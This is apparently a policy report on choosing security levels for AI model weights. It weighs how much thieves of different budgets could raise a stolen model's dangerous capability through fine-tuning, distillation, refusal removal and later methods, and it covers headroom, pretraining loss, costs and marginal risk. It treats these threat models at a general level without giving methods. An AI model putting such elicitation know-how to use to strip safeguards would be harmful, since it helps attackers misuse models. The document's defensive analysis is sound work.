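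The number of people depends on how small an effect the company wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are now the success rates with the original and improved models.

| Success with the original | Success with the improved version | People per group |
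|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | About 30 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 10% | 15% | About 680 |

If 600 people in three equal groups each worked the 156 hours that Hong and colleagues scheduled, they would spend about 94,000 hours in the laboratory. That is almost four times as many hours as in the 2025 trial, but it would only be enough to detect a doubling.

A company that wants to justify lighter security has the harder task of ruling out any uplift large enough to matter. Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. If the true success rate were 10% with both versions of the model, ruling out a gain of 5 percentage points would take about 450 people per group.

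Written tasks are much cheaper than laboratory trials. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers can detect a 10-point difference with about 63 people per group. Giving partial credit for laboratory steps would also provide more information per person. It makes sense to start with automated tests, have people use the improved model for written work if scores rise, and pay for a laboratory trial only if the written work improves too. At each stage, researchers should train people to use the model well and also test it without a user, since the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse with the models than the models could do alone.

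Even a well-funded trial can take months. Hong and colleagues began theirs in June 2025 and published in February 2026. By then, newer models had replaced the ones they tested. A company can't leave a model's weights lightly guarded while it waits for the results of such a trial.

### Why companies may not run one

A trial like this would require deliberately making a more dangerous model and giving hundreds of people access to it. Participants might learn something harmful, and the improved copy would be worth stealing, so it would need at least the security its capability warrants. These concerns already restrict simpler studies. OpenAI vetted its participants, supervised their sessions and spread the tasks across different biological agents so that nobody worked through a complete plan for one. It cited information hazards, along with cost and time, as reasons for stopping at 100 people.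 Wallace and colleagues published only a general description of how they trained gpt-oss and kept the altered weights private.

Harmless substitute tasks reduce the danger. Researchers could train the model on the skills a substitute task requires, keep the model on isolated machines, and delete it afterward. But the result is weaker evidence about harm when the substitute is less closely linked to the dangerous task.

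Until somebody runs such a trial, a company can look for a model that has already been in one and scores about the same as the improved model. The fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests, and o3 was used in the laboratory trial, so novices would probably have gained only modestly from the fine-tuned gpt-oss in 2025. This inference is rough because participants could switch between o3 and other models, and two models with equal scores may make different mistakes. It also gets weaker the further the improved model scores above every model in a published trial, and the leading models of late 2026 already score above every model in the published trials of laboratory work.

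## Allowing for methods found after the theft

A company can estimate how much a thief could improve its model by spending the thief's budget on improving it and testing the result. Even a careful estimate can go out of date, because it covers only the methods the company's engineers know at the time. A thief keeps the file and can apply any method published later.

Cheap ways to improve a model can appear after its release, as happened with reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, outsiders did not know how to train a model to reason at length, so they could not allow for it in their tests. By January 2025 the methods were public and cheap. In the s1 experiment, training that cost $19 nearly doubled the competition math score of an open model that people had already downloaded.

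Headroom is the margin a company adds to a test result for improvements that its testers missed or that somebody finds later. With headroom, a model needs stronger protection when

C + E + G(L) ≥ D.

Here C is the best score the testers reached within the thief's budget, E is an allowance for what they missed, and D is the capability threshold. G(L) is the gain the company expects from new methods over L, the time a stolen copy would still matter. Better testing can shrink E, but G and L depend on what people do after the theft, so the company has to estimate them.

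### What post-training has added to similar base models

The ideal evidence would be a record of one model, left unchanged and tested every few months with the newest methods. The closest public substitute is in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). *Measuring model capabilities* compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first training run. Later reinforcement learning doesn't affect this loss. If two models have the same loss, they probably started from equally good base models, perhaps the same one, so any difference in final ability comes mostly from post-training.

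*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the data, gives losses between 0.902 and 0.904 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores of 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4o came out 11 months before o3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successors up to 3.7 also have almost equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140 in eight months.

The best score on Epoch AI's public index rose from 147.5 to 162.5 in the year to June 2026. Anthropic adapted its index from that one, but scores on the two are not directly comparable, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Still, the gains from post-training alone look about as large as a year of progress by the whole field.

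Most thieves could not have matched those gains, because OpenAI and Anthropic had far more money, data and skill. GLM-5.3's rapid improvement over GLM-5.2 is limited evidence for the same reason.

The gains also vary with the test. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of progress around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. A company therefore shouldn't apply a growth rate from software tests to biology.

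### A fixed margin, a time limit or a forecast

The simplest form of headroom is a fixed margin in effective compute, like Anthropic's old sixfold buffer. If post-training improves by a factor of r each year, a margin of k lasts

log k / log r years.

At Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold growth a year, the sixfold margin lasts about 20 months, and doubling it to twelvefold adds only about seven and a half more months. If growth were tenfold a year, the sixfold margin would last nine months. A fixed margin is easy to state and check, but whoever picks it is making a forecast, usually without writing it down.

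Effective compute is also an awkward unit here because it includes gains in the efficiency of the first training run, which help whoever trains the next model but don't improve one that is already trained. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of efficiency gains, which imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. A company that used those figures for G would count a lot of progress that a thief can't use without training a new model.

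A time limit treats a test result as valid for a set period, such as the six months in Anthropic's 2025 policy, after which the company tests again with the latest methods. Retesting catches sudden advances that a forecast would miss, and the company can then strengthen protection for the copies it still holds. But it can't do anything about a copy that has already been stolen. A company that tests every six months and adds a six-month margin isn't prepared for a thief who keeps improving the model for longer than that, so the margin has to cover L however often the company tests.

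The third option is to forecast the gains explicitly. Davidson and colleagues recommended this in 2023 and proposed that companies restrict models projected to become dangerous through later improvements. As part of SaferAI's work on risk assessment, Eli and Joel then tried to turn the survey by Davidson and colleagues into a forecast, partly because models can be stolen or leaked. They used the survey's compute-equivalent gains to estimate how fast post-training methods improve.

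Eli and Joel called the resulting rates very rough and said their writeup was full of "(not always well-justified) guess-work". They mainly concluded that the existing data could not support a good forecast and that somebody needed to run experiments, particularly on how well different methods combine. If two methods each give a fivefold gain and work independently, together they give a 25-fold gain, but if both fix the same weakness, the second adds nothing. Eli and Joel also wanted results on dangerous tasks rather than an average across many kinds of task. Their doubts were justified. In a later hacking experiment, Wei and colleagues found that improvements don't simply add up.

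Forecasting is more developed for whole generations of models. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods by checking their predictions against known results. Some methods predict a test score directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's preferences between models, and use that to predict the score. A summary published under the same title by Apollo Research, a safety organization, shows separate forecasts for agents with basic tools and for agents with optimized tools, prompts and scaffolding.

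The difference between those two forecasts on a given date is a rough guide to E, because it shows how much a basic test can miss. Neither line's slope is a good guide to G, because much of the slope comes from new models that the thief doesn't have.

A company could measure G using its old weights. It could take a model from 2024, apply the methods of 2025 and then those of 2026 within a thief's budget, and plot the scores. Doing this for two or three old models would give a better estimate than any of the forecasts above, but the rate could still change. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have underestimated the later rise by almost half.

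### When a model crosses the threshold

Suppose a company tests a model on January 1, 2027, and it scores 50 points, where the threshold is 60. Someone steals the weights the same day. The rates below are invented.

| Assumption | Gain from new methods | Time to reach 60 | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 points a year | 30 months | July 2029 |
| Middle | 8 points a year | 15 months | April 2028 |
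| Fast | 20 points a year | 6 months | July 2027 |

If the company wants two years of headroom, it should add 8, 16 or 40 points for slow, medium or fast growth. Slow growth brings the model to 58, still below the threshold, but under the other two assumptions it needs stronger protection now. The decision therefore depends on the growth rate, and nobody currently has good data on it.

Steady growth is also a simplification. Under the middle assumption, the model would score 54 after six months. If someone then published a method worth another 8 points, its score would jump to 62 and cross the threshold nine months early.

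### How long the theft matters

Meanwhile, other models improve too. Once anyone can download a model as dangerous as the stolen one, the theft adds little to the risk. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

Suppose the stolen model was the best in the world, and open models are six months behind and gain 15 points a year, including whatever their users add. The best open model then reaches 50 in July 2027 and 60 in March 2028. Under the slow and middle assumptions, open models reach the threshold before the stolen model does, so the theft makes little difference. Under the fast assumption, the thief has a dangerous model eight months before everyone else can get one.

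More generally, if the model starts d points below the threshold, that exposed period lasts

lag + d/o − d/g,

where o is the yearly gain of open models, g is the yearly gain of the stolen one, and a negative answer means no exposure. The lag alone is a bad estimate of how long a theft matters. A six-month lag gives eight months of exposure in the fast case and none in the middle one. If the lag were a year, the middle case would also be exposed, for five months.

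The lag could well be longer than the institute's figure for the models that most need protection. Companies have unreleased models that are stronger than the ones they sell, and if a thief takes one three months before its release, the lag is three months longer. Open models may also stay behind for longer in biology, particularly if their developers filter out dangerous material. But the lag could also be shorter, because the institute thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, and GLM-5.3 has come out since. A company should use a separate lag for each kind of danger and update it whenever a strong open model appears.

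Even a short lead can do lasting damage. A criminal group with eight months' exclusive use of a hacking model could break into many companies before defenders had anything as good.

### Estimating potential before post-training is finished

A company has to guard a model from the day training starts, when test scores are still a poor guide to the finished version. It therefore needs another early sign of what the model could become.

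Training compute is known earliest, since the company plans it in advance, but it has become a weak guide to the finished model. GPT-4.5 was a very large model, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California's SB 53.

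Effective compute accounts for better methods by multiplying the computing used by an efficiency factor. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 is equivalent to 4.5 × 10^26 operations with 2024 methods, well over California's line. The factor is hard to measure because some methods help much more in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. A company that measured such a technique only in small experiments would badly underestimate its large model's effective compute.

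Pretraining loss avoids some of this, because the company measures the result of training rather than what went into it. To compute the loss, the company takes the same −log q(w) that a student minimizes in distillation, except that w is now the word that actually came next, and averages it over text the model has not seen. Perplexity, the other common form, is e raised to the power of the loss (with natural logarithms). A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Kaplan writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

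### What the debate over pacing adds

Loss became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and proposed that developers use them to set shared limits. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed perplexity as the measure. They wanted companies to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and they wanted the limits to loosen as safety methods improve. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

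The proposal is about how fast to develop AI, and a good measure for that purpose may be a bad one for security, or the reverse. Kaplan's first objection concerns a property of loss that is bad for pacing development but good for security. Loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss can stop a weaker model before a stronger one. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 has a lower loss (0.876), even though it scores only 137 on Anthropic's index and o3 scores 149.

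Loss doesn't reflect post-training, which is partly an advantage for a company worried about theft, because a rich thief can redo the post-training. GPT-4o scored 22 points below o3 with nearly the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. A company that went by scores would have guarded GPT-4o much less strongly than o3, while one that went by loss would have guarded them alike. Guarding them alike would have been right against a state that could afford the reinforcement learning, but a waste of money against a gang that couldn't. It makes sense to use the finished model's score for thieves with small budgets and the loss for those who can pay for another full round of training.

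A company can rank its models by loss, but loss doesn't show whether any of them is dangerous. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among four difficulties that Pachocki had acknowledged. The others are that loss is hard to compare across companies, that it leaves out advances after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. The difficulty of comparing companies hardly matters here, because a company choosing security levels can compare its own models on the same text. If an earlier model crossed a threshold after post-training, the company can treat any new base model with an equal or lower loss as if it had crossed too, until tests show otherwise. The choice of text does matter, because OpenAI, for example, measured loss on its own code, which probably reveals more about a model's potential for hacking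 than for biology.

Companies could also deliberately make the figure look worse. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any word containing one, so its perplexity is infinite. They think auditors would catch a trick this crude, but that catching subtler ones might require inspecting the training methods and retraining the model to recover hidden abilities. A company that uses loss only internally has less reason to cheat, unless a worse figure would let it spend less on security.

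Limits on loss would affect how much headroom a company needs. Kaplan expects them to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which would speed up the discovery of methods that a thief could apply to old weights. Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep inventing better pretraining methods without using them, and that someone could steal those too. They also find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If that forecast is right, the weights companies hold now have far more potential than their test scores suggest. A company should at least include its own unpublished methods in its headroom, since a thief may have them too.

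Pretraining loss has also started to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits a trend to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 would take more than a year at the old rate and about two months at the new one.

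In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argues that much of this was a backlog, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the fall should slow again. METR has also noted that broader measures of capability did not speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output.

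Stolen weights do not improve when new models reach a lower loss, but the thief gets better teachers for distillation, and the stolen model's lead shortens if open developers make the same advances. The company's next base model is a more immediate problem. At the old rate of improvement, a company could assume that a new base model was only slightly better than the last and keep the same protection until it had finished testing. That assumption is unsafe at the new rate, because a base model could be much better than the last one before post-training begins. The company should therefore have the stronger protection ready when pretraining starts.

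## Choosing the security level, and the case against using potential

By this stage a company has estimated how capable each kind of thief could make its model, and how capable the model would have to be for that thief to do serious harm with it. It must now use those estimates to choose a security level. Anthropic's 2025 policy suggests how. Anthropic left determined states off the list of attackers to defend against only because it expected testing to confirm that they would gain little from the model. By that reasoning, a company can choose not to defend against an attacker only if stealing the model would not help that attacker much.

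Applied to every attacker, this becomes a general rule: choose the lowest security level such that any attacker able to defeat it would still be unable to make the model dangerous. Level s is high enough if

C(a) + H < D(a) for every attacker a who can defeat s.

C(a) is the best score the company's testers reach with attacker a's budget, H is the headroom, and D(a) is the score at which the model becomes dangerous in that attacker's hands. D(a) is higher for a state than for a gang because a state already has experts and weapons programs that a gang lacks, and only a more capable model would add to them.

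### Two models, two attackers

The numbers in this example are invented. SL3 stops criminals, and only SL5 stops a determined state. The company keeps every model at SL2 or above.

| | Criminals | Determined state |
|---|---|---|
| Level that stops them | SL3 | SL5 |
| Score at which the model becomes dangerous | 60 | 80 |
| Model X, which scores 50 now | 53 after improvement | 61 after improvement |
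| Model Y, which scores 45 now | 63 after improvement | 72 after improvement |

If the company looks only at current capability, both models can stay at SL2, since their scores of 50 and 45 are below both thresholds. If it looks at potential, X can still stay at SL2, but criminals could raise Y to 63, so Y needs SL3 even though it scores lower than X today. Y doesn't need SL5, because even a state could raise it only to 72.

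A real company would consider more attackers than this example does. The example never calls for SL4 because it includes no ordinary state operation, which is the kind of attack SL4 should stop. The company would also have to define "able to defeat", since even RAND says only that SL3 will probably stop the attackers it is meant for.

### How much depends on the headroom

The results so far include no headroom. Adding it changes them as follows.

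| Headroom | X: criminals, state | Level for X | Y: criminals, state | Level for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53, 61 | SL2 | 63, 72 | SL3 |
| 5 | 58, 66 | SL2 | 68, 77 | SL3 |
| 7 | 60, 68 | SL3 | 70, 79 | SL3 |
| 8 | 61, 69 | SL3 | 71, 80 | SL5 |
| 10 | 63, 71 | SL3 | 73, 82 | SL5 |

Five points of headroom don't change either model's security level, while ten raise X to SL3 and Y to SL5. Within most of the range, the amount of headroom doesn't affect the levels, but going from six points to eight raises both, and nobody can currently estimate headroom to within two points.

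The choice of level is just as sensitive to the other inputs. With five points of headroom, X is two points below the criminals' threshold and Y is three points below the state's. Some of the biology tests in OpenAI's gpt-oss study had margins of error that wide. The thresholds are guesses too. If a trial showed that criminals needed a score of 64 rather than 60 to do serious harm, Y could go back to SL2 with no headroom.

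A company can at least make the guess visible by publishing the headroom at which each model would need a higher level, which is seven points for X and eight for Y. Outsiders can then argue about whether new methods are likely to add that much while a stolen copy still matters. If the company says only that it used a five-point margin, nobody can tell whether it chose five because six or seven would have been expensive. Publishing the thresholds also shows where more testing would help, since X's level depends on what criminals could do with it and Y's next step up depends on what a state could do.

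### Would nearly every model need top security?

Setting separate danger thresholds for states and criminals keeps a rule based on potential from putting almost every model at SL5. A state that raises X to 61 still can't do anything it couldn't do before. With one threshold for everybody, almost every model would need SL5, because an attacker with a billion dollars can make almost any model dangerous. If the threshold were 60 for states as well as criminals, both X and Y would need SL5 even without headroom.

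This answer gets weaker as models improve. A new model that already scores 75 needs only five more points to become useful to a state, and in time most leading models could be that close. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, considers it plausible that biological abilities will jump within six to twelve months as sharply as hacking ability did with Anthropic's Mythos. If that happens, the rule will call for SL5 for many new models, and rightly, because those models would help a state do something new. Smaller and older models could stay at lower levels.

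A related problem, and a harder one to answer, is that the company has a reason to avoid finding out that a model needs more security. GovAI notes that Anthropic's old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly protections or even a pause. Testing for potential makes this worse. If an engineer finds a cheap way to raise Y by 18 points, the company faces a large security bill, and testers can easily miss such improvements by not looking very hard. The company therefore needs to set a minimum amount that testers must spend, and some of the testers should come from outside the company.

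### What strong security costs

The lower levels are fairly cheap. RAND's work on protecting AI research methods found that measures at those levels are close to good industry practice, which most leading developers may already follow. The middle levels cost more. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5–10% of its employees. At a company of 2,000, that is 100 to 200 people, or $30 million to $60 million a year if each costs $300,000.

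SL5 is far more expensive. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them. Work in them would also be slow. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, two people would have to approve each critical operation, and staff would have to move large amounts of data between sites by carrying encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites training a model together might exchange updates by disk once a day.

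Responding to security alarms is also expensive at this scale. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that monitoring methods that work in ordinary offices may not cope with the volume of data in AI training, and that containing a suspected attack can mean losing computing time. At October's price of $2.74 per chip-hour, a false alarm that stopped 100,000 H100s for six hours would waste about $1.6 million.

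The greatest cost may be lost sales. Because the SL5 network has no outside connection, a company could not use it to serve customers over the internet in the usual way. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, and they expect such a company to get more value from using its best models internally than from selling them. They may be right about that company, but one that depends on selling Y could go out of business if it moved Y to SL5.

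These costs are a good reason to avoid unnecessary protection, and measuring potential can help with that. In the example without headroom, the measurement lets the company keep X at SL2, while a cautious company that hadn't tested X might pay for SL3.

Companies can also prepare for a higher security level without taking on its full burden straight away. Nevo argues that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because a company can wait to use them until a model needs them. Anthropic did this at a lower level. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began building the protections while its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them.

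Some models are cheap to protect because few people use them. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave moving weights to an isolated, single-purpose network as an example of a stopgap. If Y is now an old model that earns little, the company can delete it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the duty to secure a model's weights ends when the company publishes them or securely deletes them.

Whether the remaining cost is worth paying depends on who would bear the harm from a theft. Suppose stronger security would cut the yearly chance that a state steals Y from 10% to 4%, and a theft would do $50 billion of harm. The improvement is worth $3 billion a year to society, but only $150 million a year to the company if it would bear 5% of the harm. Nevo gives this as one reason the market won't provide enough security. Another is that companies that spend heavily on security fall behind competitors that don't.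 So a company may be right that SL5 costs too much for it, even if SL5 is worth the cost to society.

### Whether anyone can be held to an estimate

Two honest teams could spend the same budget on the same model and get different scores, so a company could get a lower score by assigning the work to its weaker team. If potential is this uncertain, a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had chosen too low a level. Anthropic dropped its own numbers partly because the science was too immature.

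But a company can test potential well enough to inform a decision. The results of Wallace and colleagues contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights of gpt-oss. Tests of current capability are similarly imprecise, as the fivefold gap between two testers' scores for GLM-5.3 showed. A regulator that rejected tests of potential for being imprecise would also have to reject most of the tests companies already use.

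A rule can reasonably bind a company only to the procedure. It could require the company to spend $1 million on improving a model by a certain date, using a published list of methods, and to hand over the results. An inspector can check whether the company did so. The regulator could set the headroom itself and apply the same figure to every company, much as building codes require structures to bear more than the expected load. The figure would be partly arbitrary, but companies couldn't choose it to suit themselves.

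Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company bore the burden of uncertainty because it had to protect any model it could not clear. Such a rule makes poor measurement expensive for the company, which gives it a reason to improve its tests. The rule also adds to the temptation to test gently, so inspectors should see how the tests were done as well as the scores.

The objection still mostly holds for states. No company will spend a state's budget on a trial run, so its estimate for a state is largely extrapolated from its own later post-training. In the example, the choice between SL3 and SL5 for Y depends entirely on that estimate. The estimate is therefore least reliable where a mistake would do the most harm, and no inspection regime can fix this.

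### When an open model is just as dangerous

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of other available models and sources. If an open model has as much potential as the company's model, theft of the company's model adds little risk, and guarding it heavily seems to waste money.

Several companies allow for this. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that 13 organizations had published by October 2025 and found that at least six took competitors' models into account in some way. Google DeepMind may lower its recommended security for a model that is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker protection. OpenAI sets more conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that a competitor has a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards, judge that overall risk will not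 meaningfully rise, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

The reasoning is sound for a single decision about a single model, as long as the comparison is fair. To make it fair, the company should improve both models with the same budget, because two models that are equal today may not be equal after improvement. Wallace and colleagues did part of this by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a service apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with web browsing added.

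Williams and colleagues list three conditions for a company to relax its safeguards without adding to the risk of misuse. Attackers must know about an alternative model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The first two conditions are likely to hold for a thief, since anyone who can steal and run a terabyte of weights can probably also find and run an open model. The third often won't hold, because a thief can split a job between the two models or distill one into the other.

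The argument is much weaker when the other model is closed but badly guarded, because nobody may have stolen it yet. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 36%. If one company cuts its own chance to 5%, the combined chance falls to 24%. With five such companies, the same improvement by one company lowers the combined chance only from 67% to 61%. One company's security therefore still reduces the risk when others are careless, though Google DeepMind is right that it does so by less.

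Repeated decisions are the bigger worry. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available. Under the second kind of comparison, every new model can look like a small step while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of ten companies that each add 1% to the risk in a month, for a total of about 10%. If they did this every month and the increases compounded, risk would more than triple in a year. A company could also get around any limit on step size by taking smaller steps.

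The same post argues that dividing the risk among developers doesn't make it acceptable. There are only three to ten leading developers, so each one's share should be a tenth to a third of the total. If the total is a serious chance of catastrophe, even a tenth of it is far too much. Williams and colleagues make a similar point with asbestos. If a worker breathed in dangerous amounts at each of five mines, each owner could say that the other four would have caused the illness anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

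These arguments work better against releasing dangerous models than against adjusting their security. Once OpenAI published gpt-oss, the next developer could compare its own model against it. Weak security on a closed model doesn't change what everyone else can use unless the model leaks. So it is reasonable to lower the security level when an open model with equal potential is already on thousands of computers, but not because a competitor is careless or because somebody may publish a similar model soon.

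The company should still report the total risk. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what competitors have already done. If a comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These requirements make the drift easier to notice but don't stop it.

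### If nobody can keep out a determined state

The rule can also require a level that doesn't exist. With ten points of headroom, Y needs SL5. Nevo writes that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, doesn't think SL5 is currently possible either. Thiergart and colleagues are more hopeful, but they leave open whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand such attackers.

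Planning only for criminals and accepting that states will get what they want, as some people recommend, gives up useful protection. A state can give top priority to only a few operations at a time, so a company that reaches SL4 may force it to choose between the model and other targets. Delay also helps, because if a theft takes two years instead of six months, open models may have caught up by the time it succeeds.

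Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a state that learned the research methods and had enough chips could train its own model. RAND notes that these methods are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation. Past a certain point, additional spending may do more good protecting the methods than the weights.

If a company can't reach the security level a model needs, it can stop developing the model, delete it, or keep it under the best protection available and accept the remaining risk. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, deletion was the last resort for a model that needed ASL-3 security if temporary measures could not protect it well enough. The company would also have paused training equally capable models. Its 2026 policy relies more on reporting the risk. GovAI prefers honesty about such limits to promises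 that a company won't keep. That is sensible, but honesty doesn't make the weights harder to steal, so the company also needs a good argument for keeping the model at all.

Governments could shorten the list of attackers that companies must defend against, which no company can do by itself. Anthropic recommends that companies defend their most capable models against the strongest plausible attackers outside "a credible industry-wide safety regime". Members would not have to treat each other as threats. Under the rule, a state reliably bound by an agreement would no longer count as an attacker, and Y might then need only SL3 or SL4.

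### Simpler rules

Using **current capability with a wide margin** avoids the cost of improving the model. The company adds, say, 15 points to today's score and checks which thresholds the total reaches. In the example, this puts Y at 60 and X at 65, so both need SL3. That is the level Y's potential calls for before any headroom is added, but it is more than X needs. A margin of 10 is worse, because it moves X to SL3 and leaves Y at SL2. No single margin can put X at SL2 and Y at SL3, because X starts with the higher score.

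The margin works well when all models can improve by about the same amount. That may be roughly true of finished models that one company built in similar ways. The margin fails when a company has both a finished model and an unfinished one, because the unfinished model scores lower and can improve far more.

**One high level for all leading models** requires even less testing. A company that has to build SL3 for Y can usually keep X in the same buildings, under the same staff, for little extra money. A single level gives the same answer as potential when the models are all about equally easy to improve, or when the most improvable one sets the level for the rest. But choosing that level is difficult. SL3 for everything would leave Y exposed to a state if the right headroom is ten points, while SL5 for everything would make X very hard to sell, so the company still needs to know the potential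 of at least its most worrying model.

**Levels based on training compute** have the advantage that the company knows the figure before training begins. But compute has become a weak guide to potential, because developers' methods differ and many do a lot of post-training. A model's training compute also stays the same when somebody discovers a cheap way to improve an old model.

A fixed threshold can cover too many models as well as too few. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice says its lead drafters assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. It warns that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations may soon fail to single out the most advanced models, since estimates suggest that hundreds will exceed it within a few years. Compute is more useful as an early trigger. A company can put every large training run under strong protection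 from the first day, then lower the level if tests of potential support it. Starting with weak protection and raising it later doesn't work, because a thief may already have a copy.

For a company with a few similar models, the sensible compromise is to set one security level for all of them, based on the potential of the model that is easiest to improve. Separate levels are worth the extra work when the models differ a lot, or when the next level up would stop the company from selling something.

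### What an outside reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer who sees only the final scores can't tell a model with little potential from one that nobody tried hard to improve. The European Commission's chapter already gives regulators much of what they need. It requires companies to describe how they tried to get the most out of the model, provide at least five random samples of its work from each relevant test, explain how their security meets its goal, and list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For potential, those conditions should include the break-even headroom for each attacker.

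| What to ask for | Sign of a weak assessment |
|---|---|
| A list of attackers, each with a budget, a time limit and a danger threshold | One unnamed "malicious actor", or a threshold that fits only novices |
| Records of what the testers spent on each kind of improvement | A large assumed budget and a small actual one |
| Scores throughout training, and at several levels of spending on each task | A single final score |
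| Results from fine-tuning, tools and distillation, alone and together | Only the removal of refusals |
| Evidence that links the test to real harm | A benchmark score with no human trial or expert judgment behind it |
| The headroom, the reasons for it and the figure at which the level would change | "An appropriate margin" |
| Open models improved with the same budget, if the company claims that theft would add little | Published scores for unmodified open models |
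| Results of recent attempts to break in | A list of security policies |
| A date for the next review, and events that would bring it forward | No plan to retest old models |

The break-in tests need particular care, because choosing the right security level doesn't help if the company hasn't reached it. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for checks on a sample of its controls and for independent attacks by experienced specialists. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which US intelligence agencies carry out real attacks on strategically important AI systems, sometimes starting with an employee's credentials. Commercial testers can't legally or practically imitate much of what a state would do, so an SL4 or SL5 rating based only on their tests is hard to believe.

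Reviewers also need independence and access. Anthropic's current policy bars outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company, gives them nearly unredacted reports and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But it guarantees such a review only when a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information. GovAI says that in other cases Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework". An assessment of potential should get an outside review much earlier, because Y could be dangerous in a criminal's hands long before it could automate AI research.

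An assessment of Y might contain no false statements and still be weak. It could report that Y scores 45, well below the danger threshold of 60, and that engineers gained only three points by spending $30,000 on fine-tuning. It could also say that theft would make little difference because an open model scores 46, and that the company's security meets or exceeds industry standards. The reviewer should ask for the training curve. If the score was still rising when the $30,000 ran out, the company has not shown that criminals with $1 million would stop short of 60, and Y should move to SL3 until the company shows this.
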